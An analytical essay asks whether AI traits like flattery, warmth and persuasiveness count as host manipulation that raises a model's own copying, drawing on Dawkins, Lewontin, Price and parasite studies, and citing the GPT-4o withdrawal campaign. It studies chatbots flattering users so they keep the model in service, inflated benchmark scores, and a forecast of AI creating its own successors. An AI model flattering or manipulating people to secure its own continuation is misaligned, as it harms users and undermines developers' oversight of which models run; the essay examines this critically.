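# Host manipulation and extended phenotypes as a model for AI traits that increase their own copying

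## The claim and its five premises

In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and some users have campaigned ever since to get it back. One of their petitions had 23,930 signatures on 11 October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI had first withdrawn GPT-4o in August 2025, but protests led it to restore the model. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth.

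By the users' own account, then, a trait of the software led them to act, and their action kept it running. This looks similar to the way some parasites change their hosts' behaviour and spread more as a result. Biologists call this host manipulation if natural selection favoured the effect because it helps the parasite spread. AI models are not alive, but like parasites, they cannot copy themselves unaided. People and companies copy them, and a model's flattery, emotional pull or persuasiveness may influence which models those people keep. The question is whether such traits are manipulation in the biologists' sense or are better described as selective breeding, product design, mutual benefit or accident.

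### How a model gains and loses copies

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is a very large file of numbers (its weights) together with the code that runs them. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto processors in a data centre, and the same file can run on thousands of machines at once. When the last machine stops running it, the model stops answering, though the file may stay in storage for years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to store the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists, as 量子位 reported.

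A model's copying machinery is everything outside the model that copies it or keeps it running: users, companies, developers and data centres. A copy event is any act by this machinery that increases or maintains the model's presence. There are six main kinds.

- Serving the model to users. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, signed an agreement worth 65 million dollars a year with the cloud company Crusoe to run its model Inkling, other open models and customised versions.
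- Keeping it in service when its maker could have switched it off. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in August 2025. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still lets paying users talk to it.
- Downloading it. Inkling's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can hold a copy. OpenAI has not published those of GPT-4o, which is why part of the campaign now asks for them.
- Fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further for a narrower use, as when a law firm trains a downloaded model on its own contracts.
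- Distilling it, which means training another model to reproduce its answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on the output of its large model R1.
- Training a successor from it. Feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, by OpenAI's account, including their personality.

Serving, keeping or downloading a model leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning, distilling and training a successor each produce a different model that resembles the older one, perhaps only slightly. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.1 concerns what users liked about GPT-4o and does not establish that any of GPT-4o's weights or answers went into the new model. So a model's copying rate (how many copies it leaves relative to its rivals, which biologists call fitness) depends on which events one counts. By OpenAI's figures,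 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026, so the model was close to extinct in ChatGPT if one counts only running copies, but not if one also counts its influence on successors.

It is also unclear whether a thousand machines running one file are a thousand models or one. Botanists have long had the same argument about plants. A grove of quaking aspen can look like hundreds of trees but be a single root system, and all Red Delicious apple trees derive from one tree in Iowa. Some botanists treat each such clone as one scattered individual. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects this as a general rule. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he points out that a dividing bacterium would then not reproduce unless it mutated, although bacteria plainly evolve. He argues that if strawberry runners vary, differ in how many further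 runners they put out, and pass on their differences, that is enough for Darwinian change, whether or not one calls it reproduction. The same relaxed standard suits models, so identical and imperfect copies both count.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Copying alone does not amount to evolution. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. Biologists usually shorten these to variation, differential reproduction and heredity. Lewontin noted that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so the resemblance could pass through genes or culture. He also noted that they do not require competition for scarce resources, since two strains of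 bacteria that divide at different speeds undergo selection even when food is plentiful.

Nothing in the list restricts natural selection to living things, and people have applied it to ideas, firms and software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied it to AI and gave an early statement of the view that competition among companies and armed forces will select among AI systems. Systems differ in their goals and abilities, and some spread more than others. Developers customise old systems, imitate them, and reuse their designs and training data even when training a new one from scratch. Hendrycks noted that people can be more likely to adopt a product if it is useful or merely appears useful.

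His argument is mostly a forecast about future agents, and he sets a low standard for heredity, requiring only some similarity between one generation of systems and the next. AI development as a whole easily meets this standard, but that tells us very little about any particular trait. Two generations of chatbot may share an architecture and still differ greatly in how much they flatter users.

A formula that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows why the particular trait matters. In the notation of Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, it reads:

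ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Let Z measure how much a model flatters its users, and let W be its copying rate. The left side is the change in average flattery from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is positive if the more flattering models leave more copies. The second is the average change in flattery from a model to its descendants, weighted by copying rate.

Suppose one chatbot has a flattery score of 2 and leaves three descendants, while another has a score of 1 and leaves one. If every descendant is a faithful copy, the average score rises from 1.5 to 1.75, and the first term accounts for the whole gain of 0.25. If the developer instead trains one of the flatterer's descendants down to a score of 1, the second term becomes −0.25 and the average stays at 1.5, even though flattery still led to more copies. The textbook chapter makes the same point with large and small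 organisms.

The chapter adds that persistence, as well as reproduction, can link an ancestor to its descendant. This makes the idea easier to apply to models, which often persist by being kept running, without being copied.

The formula doesn't show why the flatterer left three descendants. Its maker might have had more money or made it the default in a popular app. Most biologists distinguish selection from drift, the accidental success of some individuals over others, though Godfrey-Smith is a little suspicious of how sharply they do so. The distinction is hard to do without for chatbots, because a few large companies make most of the copying decisions and one commercial accident can change the totals substantially.

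### Why a model is a scaffolded reproducer

In the 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith sorted things that reproduce into three families, which he restated as follows in a later chapter, *Individuals* (2018). Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, have the machinery of reproduction inside them. Collective reproducers, such as human beings, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers depend entirely on machinery outside them. A virus must enter a cell and induce it to copy the viral genetic material and build new protein coats. A gene cannot reproduce on its own either, and cells copy it as they divide. The boundaries between the families are gradual. Mitochondria, for example, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have kept only a remnant of their independence.

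A language model belongs with the viruses and genes, since people or their computers carry out every copy event on the list above. The philosopher James Griesemer would not count copying a file as reproduction, because he requires some of the parent's material to go into the offspring. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is the retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. They evolve even though the infected cell makes every part of the new virus particle and the parent contributes only its form, as happens when a file is copied from one disk to another.

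Lewontin's paper describes an experiment that comes close to the AI claim in miniature. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The RNA could do nothing alone. Copying errors produced variants, and some of these took over the mixture. One spread because it copied faster when the building blocks were in short supply, and the proposed explanation was that it altered the shape of the enzyme and made the enzyme work more efficiently. If that is right, a molecule that could not copy itself changed the machine that copied it, and left more copies as a result. (Another variant doubled in 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original, when a drug that inhibits copying was present. Without the drug the two were level, so its advantage existed only in one environment.)

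A scaffolded reproducer is copied by machinery outside itself. It may exploit that machinery, as viruses do, or serve it, as most genes do in the cells that copy them. Calling a model scaffolded therefore identifies where its copies come from but leaves the rest of the claim open.

*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (Bagiński, 2026) extends the idea from reproduction to agency, to cover things that achieve their goals only through somebody else's machinery for acting. The parasite comparison does not need that step, because it attributes no goals to the model. Hendrycks similarly defines selfishness in animals and AI systems by behaviour and its effect on propagation, so it requires no intention.

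### The five premises

The full claim, that some traits of AI models are manipulation of their copying machinery, breaks into five parts.

1. Machinery outside the model copies it.
2. Some of the model's traits raise its copying rate by changing what people do.
3. Those traits pass to the copies.
4. The change in people's behaviour works against their interests.
5. The trait is present because it raises copying.

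The first premise is close to certain today but could become less so. Hendrycks expects that AI systems may one day allocate computing resources to create new systems of their choosing. A model that did so would be moving out of the scaffolded family, which mitochondria moved into.

The second premise is a causal claim, and testing it means comparing models that have the trait with otherwise similar models that lack it. It is also easy to satisfy, since every good product changes what people do. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome gained tabs, video and a pop-up blocker, more people downloaded it, and its rivals came to imitate it. The first three premises hold for Chrome, and the fifth very likely does too, since its developers kept the features that users wanted. The fourth, harm to users, does not hold, so it would be odd to call Chrome a parasite.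 If the fourth premise also fails for chatbots, their relationship with users is mutualism, in which both sides benefit.

A separate difficulty with the fourth premise is that "people" covers several parties. A user may enjoy praise that does him no good while the company that serves the model earns money from his visits. The trait then harms one part of the copying machinery and benefits another, so whether the premise holds depends on whose decisions led to the copying.

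If the third premise fails while the second and fourth hold, flattering models still harm people, but the flattery doesn't build up from one model to the next, because each successor starts afresh. In the formula above, the second term cancels the first.

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns history. A trait can raise copying, pass to the copies and do damage without any of this explaining why the trait is there. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and a model might learn to flatter simply because raters like agreement. Any extra copies would then be a by-product, since the flattery was not selected for raising copying. This matters in practice because if flattery is a by-product of training, a developer can remove it by repairing the training. If flattery is common because flattering models win more users, a developer who removes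 it loses users to one who does not, and the trait returns in another developer's model.

Even if all five premises were true, one objection would remain, that people who choose which models to keep are breeding them, much as growers bred apples.

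## Extended phenotypes and what the theory requires

A grower grafts an apple tree because of its fruit, and his decision gives the tree more copies. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins asked whether behaviour in one organism can count as an effect of genes in another. His theory provides two tests for the claim that an AI model's traits influence the people who copy it.

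### From the body outwards

An organism's phenotype is everything its genes help to produce, including its anatomy, chemistry and behaviour. Biologists traditionally took it to end at the skin. Dawkins instead started from the gene, arguing that adaptations benefit replicators, the things that leave copies of themselves, and that the main replicators are genes or short stretches of DNA. Selection acts on a gene only through its effects, so a gene whose effects lead to more copies becomes common, even when those effects harm the organism. The philosopher David Spurrett, in *The Extended Cuckoo*, gives the example of the Medea gene in flour beetles, which becomes more common relative to its rivals by causing some of the beetles' young to die during development, even though the parents lose offspring.

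Once the gene is the beneficiary, the skin matters less as a boundary. Caddis fly larvae live on river beds, where they cement stones and debris into portable tubular houses that shield them much as a shell shields a snail. If larvae differ genetically in how they build, and those in sturdier houses survive more often, selection will improve houses by the same process that improves shells. Genes affect the house only through the larva's behaviour, but they also affect a shell only through a long chain of steps, and Dawkins thought it arbitrary to stop following the chain at the body wall. He called the house an extended phenotype, meaning an effect that a gene has outside the body carrying it and that influences how many copies the gene leaves.

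The same reasoning applies to a beaver's dam, even though the dam creates a lake, and to decoration. A male bird of paradise may attract mates with a blue feather in his tail, while a male bowerbird uses crushed blue berries to paint the display structure he has built. In both cases, the genes responsible can spread by helping the male attract mates.

Dawkins then considered genes' effects on the bodies of other animals. Animals with rabies tend to bite more, and their saliva carries the virus. The biting does the animal no good but plausibly spreads the virus, so on this view it is a phenotype of the virus's genes, even though the animal does the biting. A cuckoo chick influences the reed warbler that feeds it through the warbler's eyes and ears, without ever entering its body. Dawkins called this genetic action at a distance. Chatbots reach people only through words, pictures and voices,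 so the cuckoo is a closer parallel for them than a parasite in the blood or brain.

Dawkins's central theorem is that animals tend to behave in ways that "maximize the survival of the genes 'for' that behaviour", whether those genes are in the animal that behaves or in another one. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, he later imagined a research centre devoted to the idea. The geneticists in its parasite wing study differences in host behaviour as phenotypes of parasite genes, and hardly care which organism a gene comes from.

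### What a "gene for" a trait is

As Spurrett explains Dawkins's usage, a gene "for" an outcome in the theorem is one that makes the outcome more likely under typical conditions, which include the organism's other genes, its normal development and its usual surroundings. No gene contains a plan of a caddis house or of a warbler's feeding trip.

The claim is therefore a comparison between rival variants. If larvae with one variant of a caddis gene pick darker stones than larvae with the other, the first variant is a gene for dark houses, even if it works by altering the larva's eyes and thousands of other genes help build the larva. If every larva had the same variant, there would be no gene for dark houses in this sense, and no variation for selection to act on. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, quote a later passage in which Dawkins described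 this as causation in a statistical sense. He wrote that mutations are sometimes followed by changes in bodies, whereas an experimenter who changes a body does not thereby change its genes.

This makes the idea easier to apply to AI. A model has no genes, and its habit of praising people may depend on many weights, but the comparison needs only two versions that differ in how much they praise. Eva Jablonka argued in *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004) that in biology too, traits and the organisms that reproduce them are a better starting point than the gene, partly because a trait can be stable over generations for several reasons.

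Dawkins also didn't restrict his reasoning to DNA. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Extended Phenotype* for the London Review of Books, reported that Dawkins meant it as a logical point that wherever we find things capable of accurate replication, we can expect them to generate effects that secure their survival. This expectation concerns what selection tends to build over many rounds of copying, and it doesn't establish that any particular effect arose that way.

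### The feedback test

The theory requires two links. Variants that pass to descendants must differ in their external effect, and the effect must then alter the copying of the variant that causes it. A simple linear model shows how the two combine. Let G be 1 for a variant with the trait and 0 for its rival, let E be the external effect, and let W be the copying rate, as in the Price formula:

E = E₀ + aG

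W = W₀ + bE + cG

Here a is the difference that the variant makes to the external effect, b is the gain in copying for each unit of that effect, and c covers every other way in which the variant influences copying. Substituting the first line into the second gives the variant's advantage over its rival:

W(1) − W(0) = ab + c

Suppose a caddis variant thickens the walls of the larva's house by one millimetre (a = 1), each millimetre adds 0.2 to the variant's copying rate (b = 0.2), and the extra work lowers that rate by 0.05 (c = −0.05). The variant's advantage is ab + c = 0.15, and it spreads because of its effect on the house. If either a or b is zero, the house contributes nothing to the advantage, although the variant may still spread if c is positive.

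In *Extended Phenotype, But Not Too Extended* (2004), Dawkins denied that a building is an extended phenotype of its architect, because its shape doesn't affect how well the architect's genes do in the gene pool. Hunter (2009), in *Extended phenotype redux*, discusses this case along with orchids that trick bees into pollinating them. The architect's genes might conceivably influence his taste, so a need not be zero, but b is. A bee that falls for an orchid's trick carries away that orchid's pollen, so the trick helps spread the genes that cause it.

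The building example is also a good reply to the claim that AI is humanity's extended phenotype, which resembles the claim about models but runs in the opposite direction. For this to be true in Dawkins's sense, some human gene would have to affect the AI systems people build and become more common because of that effect. No known gene does so. An online guide, You On AI's *Extended Phenotype (Dawkins)*, offers a cultural version in which language models are extended phenotypes of the human meme pool (memes are Dawkins's units of culture, which people copy from one another). This is possible, because models might repeat a phrase that is common in their training data, and people might then write it more often. In that case the model would help copy the phrase, whereas the manipulation claim is that people help copy the model. Both claims could be true, but evidence for one would not support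 the other.

### The niche-construction critique

Several biologists thought the feedback test leaves out too much. Kevin Laland made this objection in *Extending the Extended Phenotype* (2004). Dawkins replied in a paper the same year, which also answered critiques by Jablonka and the physiologist J. Scott Turner. Laland studies niche construction, in which organisms change their own surroundings or those of others, and so change what selection favours.

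A beaver's dam affects the copying of genes for dam-building, as Dawkins said. But the lake behind it also changes the local plants, soil and water, which changes the selection on many of the beaver's other traits. The lake can outlast the beavers that made it, so young beavers inherit it along with their genes. Turner's example is the earthworm, which still has the kidneys of a freshwater animal and copes on land by reworking the soil so it can draw water more easily. Many worms improve the soil over generations, and the improved soil has no clear edge, so it is hard to assign to any one worm's genes.

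Some of these changes have no genetic basis. Most adult humans cannot comfortably digest milk, but the genes that allow it are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming. Laland and Sterelny point out that people learn dairy farming from one another and there are no genes for it, yet it created the selection that made milk-digesting genes common. According to one model they describe, those genes could have spread within the available 6,000 years only if the children of milk drinkers reliably became milk drinkers.

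Dawkins replied that the critics were using "niche construction" for two different things. He accepted the term for changes an organism makes to its surroundings that benefit the genes responsible, and regarded these as a special case of the extended phenotype. For changes that are only by-products he proposed the term "niche changing", and he called the temptation to label them niche construction "little short of pernicious". He was also unpersuaded by the idea that causation runs in a circle from genes to environment and back. Laland and Sterelny answered that organisms that alter their surroundings consistently for long enough do cause genetic change in their own populations, through selection.

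By-products can have large consequences. In *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005) describe snails in the Negev desert that eat lichens growing inside limestone and have to swallow rock to reach them. The snails turn about a metric ton of rock per hectare into soil each year, which affects the whole desert ecosystem, though nobody thinks they evolved to make soil. But Laland and his colleagues concede that if the only feedback went to the genes behind an activity, the distinction between an adaptation and a side effect would be "of paramount importance". That feedback is what is at issue when someone calls a trait manipulation, so Dawkins's test is the right one for this narrower question.

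It is unclear how much remains in dispute. Laland wrote *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) with four sceptics, who regard dairy farming as a change in the environment, like a change of climate, followed by ordinary natural selection. The five agreed that their accounts of the milk example now differ more in style of explanation than in findings or predictions.

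The critics' point is a useful warning for AI, because a by-product can look like manipulation. Suppose a chatbot praises people only because of a flaw in its training, and its users come to expect praise. People then find blunt answers from later models cold, and the flattering models do better. In the formula this appears as a larger b for every flattering model, whoever made it. Selection for flattery would be real, although the first chatbot changed public taste only as a by-product. That selection might also continue after its original cause is gone. In some models of niche construction, a resource keeps accumulating after selection for producing it has stopped, and traits that depend on the resource keep changing in the old direction for a time. Similarly, if a developer removed the flattery, users' expectations might change more slowly than the software. All this depends on expectations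 carrying over from one chatbot to the next, much as the spread of milk-digesting genes depended on children keeping their parents' diet.

### Minds that lean on outside tools

Dawkins considered two ways to influence another animal's behaviour, from inside its body or through its senses. Spurrett argues that there is a third, drawing on philosophers who hold that thinking can take place partly outside the head. For example, a navigator can multiply by drawing a line across a printed chart. If part of his thinking happens in the chart, somebody can influence him by tampering with the chart, without touching his brain or deceiving his eyes about anything else.

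He illustrates this with an imaginary reed warbler that puts a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day when it counts three markers. A cuckoo chick, which already throws the host's eggs out of the nest, could keep the warbler working by throwing out a marker now and then. Some real jumping spiders do something similar. A web sorts vibrations by direction and strength for the spider that built it, and these predators shake the web in ways that make small spiders launch a full attack and larger ones only come to look.

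This matters for models because people use them as outside tools for remembering, summarising and weighing options. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to keep paying for it relies on it for part of that decision. People also use tools to choose between models. If a company picks a model from a public ranking, a version whose score overstates how well it performs in use will gain copies even if it doesn't flatter anyone.

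Spurrett also predicts that a method of manipulation will probably occur if it gives its producer a net benefit and the relevant selection process can find it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, Laland's co-author, had argued that shared resources are fairly safe from manipulation, since many people use them and it is hard to mislead a chosen target by, for example, altering every subway map. Spurrett answers that a casino controls everything its customers see, and that the maker of a phone app needs to control only the app. This reply seems right for chatbots, where one company controls the conversation and can vary it from user to user.

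The prediction is weaker than it seems, because it depends mostly on the two conditions and Spurrett's examples of tampering with outside tools are largely speculative. His account also covers much more than extended phenotypes. The manipulators he describes include companies and states, which can plan manipulation in advance and refine it by trial and error on their customers. A company that made its chatbot flatter people to sell subscriptions would fit his account, even though the model might gain no copies from it.

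### The tests applied to models

To call a model's trait an extended phenotype, then, we have to identify a variant, an external effect and a feedback. The table compares a hypothetical flattering chatbot with illustrative versions of Dawkins's cases.

| Case | Variant | External effect | Feedback on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddis house | A gene that changes which stones a larva picks | A sturdier house | More larvae with the gene survive |
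| Cuckoo chick | A gene that speeds up the chick's begging calls | Warblers bring more food | More chicks with the gene live to breed |
| Architect's building | A gene that affects the architect's taste | The shape of the building | None |
| Flattering chatbot | A version of a model that praises users more | Users return more often, or protest when the maker withdraws it | The maker keeps that version longer, or trains successors from it |

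The theory requires a variant to have a comparable rival. Dawkins described selection among genes as competition between variants for the same slot on a chromosome. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a position that only one version can hold, such as the default model in an app. A fair comparison would be between two versions of one model that differ only in how much they praise, offered in the same app at the same price. Comparing GPT-4o with a competitor's chatbot would not be fair, since they differ in many other ways.

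The external effect has to be something people do that affects whether the model is copied. A user who enjoys praise but behaves no differently has not helped the model spread.

The feedback has to increase copying of the variant that has the trait. If flattery brings in subscribers whose money pays for a new model with a drier manner, it has helped the company but not the flattering version. If flattery makes people fonder of chatbots in general, rival models gain as much as the flatterer does, so the trait gives it no advantage. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 is a better candidate, because user protests kept the same weights in service. But nobody could compare it with an otherwise identical GPT-4o that lacked the warmth, and some of the protesters may have wanted only a familiar tool.

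A trait could also pass both tests because a developer chose it. Spurrett notes that companies try out new versions of a product on some of their users. A developer who keeps whichever version keeps people using it longest connects the trait to its own copying. Likewise, a gene for sweeter apples leads growers to produce more trees that carry it. An extended phenotype can therefore result from breeding, without leaving the growers worse off.

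Measuring ab separately from c is a more practical problem. It requires an experiment that changes only the trait. Biologists have run such experiments on parasites. In one, they deleted a single gene from a virus that infects caterpillars, and in another, they played recordings of cuckoo chicks to reed warblers.

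## Parasites that change host behaviour, and how this is proved

An infected animal may behave strangely because the parasite evolved to make it do so, because the animal is defending itself, or because it is ill. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, a review of how insects resist disease, adds that a behaviour can benefit both host and parasite, and calls the illness explanation by the field's nickname, the "boring by-product" hypothesis. The same competing explanations apply when a chatbot flatters its users. Biologists have had much longer to learn to tell these explanations apart, but they have proved manipulation in fewer cases than popular accounts suggest.

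### Poulin's criteria and the rival explanations

In 1995 the parasitologist Robert Poulin proposed four criteria for deciding when a change in a host's behaviour is an adaptation of the parasite. One is complexity, since general weakness is unlikely to produce a behaviour with several coordinated steps. Another is a fit between the behaviour and what the parasite needs. *The Life of a Dead Ant* (Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues, 2009) mentions small lake crustaceans that normally stay near the bottom but swim up towards the light when they carry a worm that has to get into a duck. A third is independent evolution, since coincidence is a poor explanation when unrelated parasites with the same need produce the same behaviour. The last is that the behaviour should raise the parasite's transmission.

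A biologist can judge the first three by observation, but the last requires measuring how the parasite fares. Weinersmith, Liu and colleagues (2017) noted in *Tales from the crypt* that few studies had measured this. They studied a wasp that grows up in a chamber inside an oak stem. When a second wasp species parasitises it, the first wasp chews a hole in the chamber wall, plugs the hole with its head and dies. They showed experimentally that this benefits the parasite, which otherwise has to dig its own way out.

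*An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism* explains why a change in host behaviour that raises transmission can still be a by-product of infection. Every parasite takes energy from its host, and a hungrier animal spends more time looking for food and less time avoiding predators. If the parasite needs to end up inside a predator, this helps it spread, even though no parasite gene evolved to make the host take risks. And if hunger alone already produces the behaviour that suits the parasite best, selection will not favour any further mechanism.

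Injury can have a similar effect. *Zombies without puppeteers* discusses paper wasps, which desert their nests when the parasitic insect *Xenos vesparum* infects them. Sterile nylon implants also made wasps more likely to leave. The parasite may well benefit when its host leaves the nest, but the wasp may be reacting as it would to any wound.

The behaviour may also be the host's own defence. Singer, Mace and Bernays (2009), in *Self-Medication as Adaptive Plasticity*, studied caterpillars that eat more plant toxins when they have parasites. They reasoned that if this is self-medication, infection should trigger the behaviour, and eating more toxins should help infected caterpillars but harm healthy ones. In such cases, it is useful to ask whose survival or reproduction the behaviour improves. Andersen and colleagues hold that a behaviour counts as a parasite's extended phenotype only if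 researchers can show that it serves the parasite and not the host.

Researchers need to measure two quantities in the linear model from the feedback test. They find a, the parasite's effect on the host, by changing the parasite and observing the host's behaviour. They find b, the value of that effect to the parasite, by changing the host's behaviour or position and measuring how the parasite fares. None of the experiments on the five cases below measured both.

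### A fungus that makes ants bite leaves

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* infects ants in tropical forests. At the Thai site Andersen and colleagues studied, its main host is a carpenter ant that nests high in the canopy. An infected worker dies near the ground with its jaws clamped onto the underside of a leaf. The fungus then spreads through the body and grows a stalk from the base of the head. The stalk releases spores that can infect ants passing below.

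The position of the bite is consistent. Andersen and colleagues recorded 51 dead carpenter ants at a mean height of 25 centimetres, mostly on the north-northwest side of the plant. They found that 98% of the dead ants they examined had bitten a leaf vein. The air near the ground is cooler and damper than in the canopy, and fungi that attack insects need a humidity of at least 94 or 95%.

To test whether the position matters, Andersen and colleagues moved ants that had recently died. They put 16 on the ground, and 14 of these disappeared within a day, probably because of scavengers or heavy rain. The fungus grew abnormally on the other two, which were also gone within five days. They hung seven more, still attached to their leaves, 15 metres up near an ant nest. All seven were still there two weeks later, but the fungus had stopped growing and none had produced a stalk. They concluded that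 moving the ants had probably reduced the fungus's reproduction to zero.

This is good evidence for b, as the fungus does much better on a leaf near the ground than on the soil or in the canopy. But the ants were already dead, so the experiment could not test whether the fungus caused them to go to those leaves. The samples were also small, and the researchers did not move any ants and then return them to the usual height to test whether handling alone harms the fungus.

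The evidence that the fungus causes the behaviour is how complex the behaviour is and how well it suits the fungus. A sick worker that leaves its nest might be protecting its sisters from infection, but it is much harder to see how biting a leaf vein could help the colony. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* finds no apparent purpose for the bite except to help the parasite reproduce. The precision of the behaviour also varies with the host. Andersen and colleagues found that ants of another genus, which the fungus rarely infects, also bite leaves, but at a mean height of 78 centimetres and with far more variation. They suggest that the fungus is less well adapted to these hosts.

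Healthy foragers may have adapted to the parasite by avoiding places where dead ants accumulate. For *Graveyards on the Move*, researchers examined every leaf in 1,360 square metres of the forest and found patches with up to 26 dead ants per square metre. These patches contained 2,243 dead ants but only two live ants of the main host species.

In *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks* (2017), Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct infected ants in three dimensions. The fungus had invaded muscle fibres throughout the body and its cells had joined into networks, but it had left the brain intact, although popular accounts often describe it as taking over the ant's brain. One reconstruction, reproduced by the biology blog Why Evolution Is True in *The astounding way a fungus controls the behavior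 of “zombie ants”* (2017), shows 25 connected fungal cells around a single jaw muscle fibre.

The brain may still play a part. According to *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* (2017), a press release from Pennsylvania State University, earlier work had shown that the fungus may alter the brain chemically. David Hughes, a co-author of the study, suggested that the fungus might preserve the brain to keep the ant alive until it bites. *The First of Us* proposes that the fungus manipulates ants with a small protein that binds to a scramblase, an enzyme that moves fats across cell membranes. Will, Attardo and de Bekker (2023), in *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease*, still considered the mechanisms incompletely understood. They also point out that some parasitic worms and some viruses make their hosts climb, so the behaviour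 fits Poulin's criterion of independent evolution well.

### A virus gene that makes caterpillars climb

Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars hide from birds by day in bark crevices or on the soil. Those infected with a baculovirus (one of a family of viruses that attack insects) climb to the top of the tree just before they die. Their bodies then liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which rain helps to spread.

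*A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (Hoover, Grove and colleagues, 2011) traced the climb to a single virus gene, *egt*, which encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The researchers infected caterpillars with six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with a working *egt*. Two had a foreign gene inserted into *egt*, which disabled it. In the last two, researchers had removed such an insertion and restored *egt*. Each caterpillar lived in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb.

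Caterpillars infected with the natural strains died high in the bottles. Those infected with the disabled versions behaved much the same at first, but late in the infection they returned to the bottom and died there. When the gene was restored, infected caterpillars again died high up.

Of the five cases, this experiment is the best evidence for (a). It compares versions of a virus that differ at one gene, which is the comparison required by Dawkins's sense of a "gene for" a behaviour. The restored versions matter as much as the disabled ones, because they make it unlikely that accidental damage elsewhere in the virus caused the change in behaviour.

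However, the experiment did not measure b. The bottles had no rain, leaves or healthy caterpillars to infect, so the experiment could not show that dying higher up leads to more infections. The evidence for that step is the observation that rain helps spread the virus.

It is also unclear how the gene produces the climb. Hoover and colleagues noted that low hormone levels might keep infected caterpillars in better condition, so that they continue to look for leaves later in the infection. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* reports that in another moth, *egt* promotes death at the top of the plant by prolonging the caterpillar's life. The review *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* points out that viruses that block moulting also prolong their host's feeding, which gives the viruses more time to multiply.

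If so, *egt* could raise the virus's copying rate even if the height at which the caterpillar dies made no difference. In the linear model, this benefit belongs in c, and the climb might be a by-product of it. Deleting the gene removes both effects, so counting the resulting viruses would not show how much the climb contributed. To separate the effects, an experimenter would have to control the height at which caterpillars die, much as Andersen and colleagues moved their ants.

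The result also does not hold for every virus. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* reports that deleting *egt* reduces climbing in two combinations of virus and caterpillar but has no effect on behaviour with two other baculoviruses. A trait that affects behaviour in one host can therefore have no visible effect in another.

Deleting a second baculovirus gene, *ptp*, reduces the extra movement that infection causes in silkworms, but it also weakens the virus generally. *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity* reports that the protein *ptp* encodes is part of the virus particle. Without it, the virus is less infectious and viral genes are much less active in several tissues, especially the brain. The reduced movement therefore doesn't show that controlling behaviour is the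 gene's only function. The virus seems to have acquired both *egt* and *ptp* from an ancestral host, so neither gene originated as a way to control caterpillars.

### Toxoplasma, rabies and exaggerated claims

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in the intestines of cats and their relatives. It also infects many other warm-blooded animals and forms long-lasting cysts in their muscles and brains. Infected rodents become less afraid of cats, which looks like a good example of manipulation because a cat that eats an infected rodent takes in the parasite.

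The case was appealing largely because the change seemed so specific. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) summarised evidence that infected rats approached cat odours, which rats normally avoid, but reacted normally to the smell of other predators and had normal results on tests of smell, social behaviour, fear and anxiety. House and colleagues also found changed activity in brain areas that rats need for defensive behaviour. General illness would be unlikely to remove the fear of cats without affecting the other behaviours tested.

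Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, found that infection did not reduce only mice's fear of cats. Infected mice were less anxious in general. They spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, explored more, and quickly touched a researcher's gloved hand that uninfected mice avoided. When they put an anaesthetised rat in the arena, uninfected mice stayed hidden, while infected mice were more willing to approach.

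In the odour tests, infected mice were clearly attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only new smell. When Boillat and colleagues let them choose between bobcat, fox and guinea pig urine and the smell of their own bedding, infected mice spent more time than uninfected ones with the fox and guinea pig smells but showed no particular interest in the bobcat. Testing bobcat urine alone would have misleadingly suggested a special attraction to cats.

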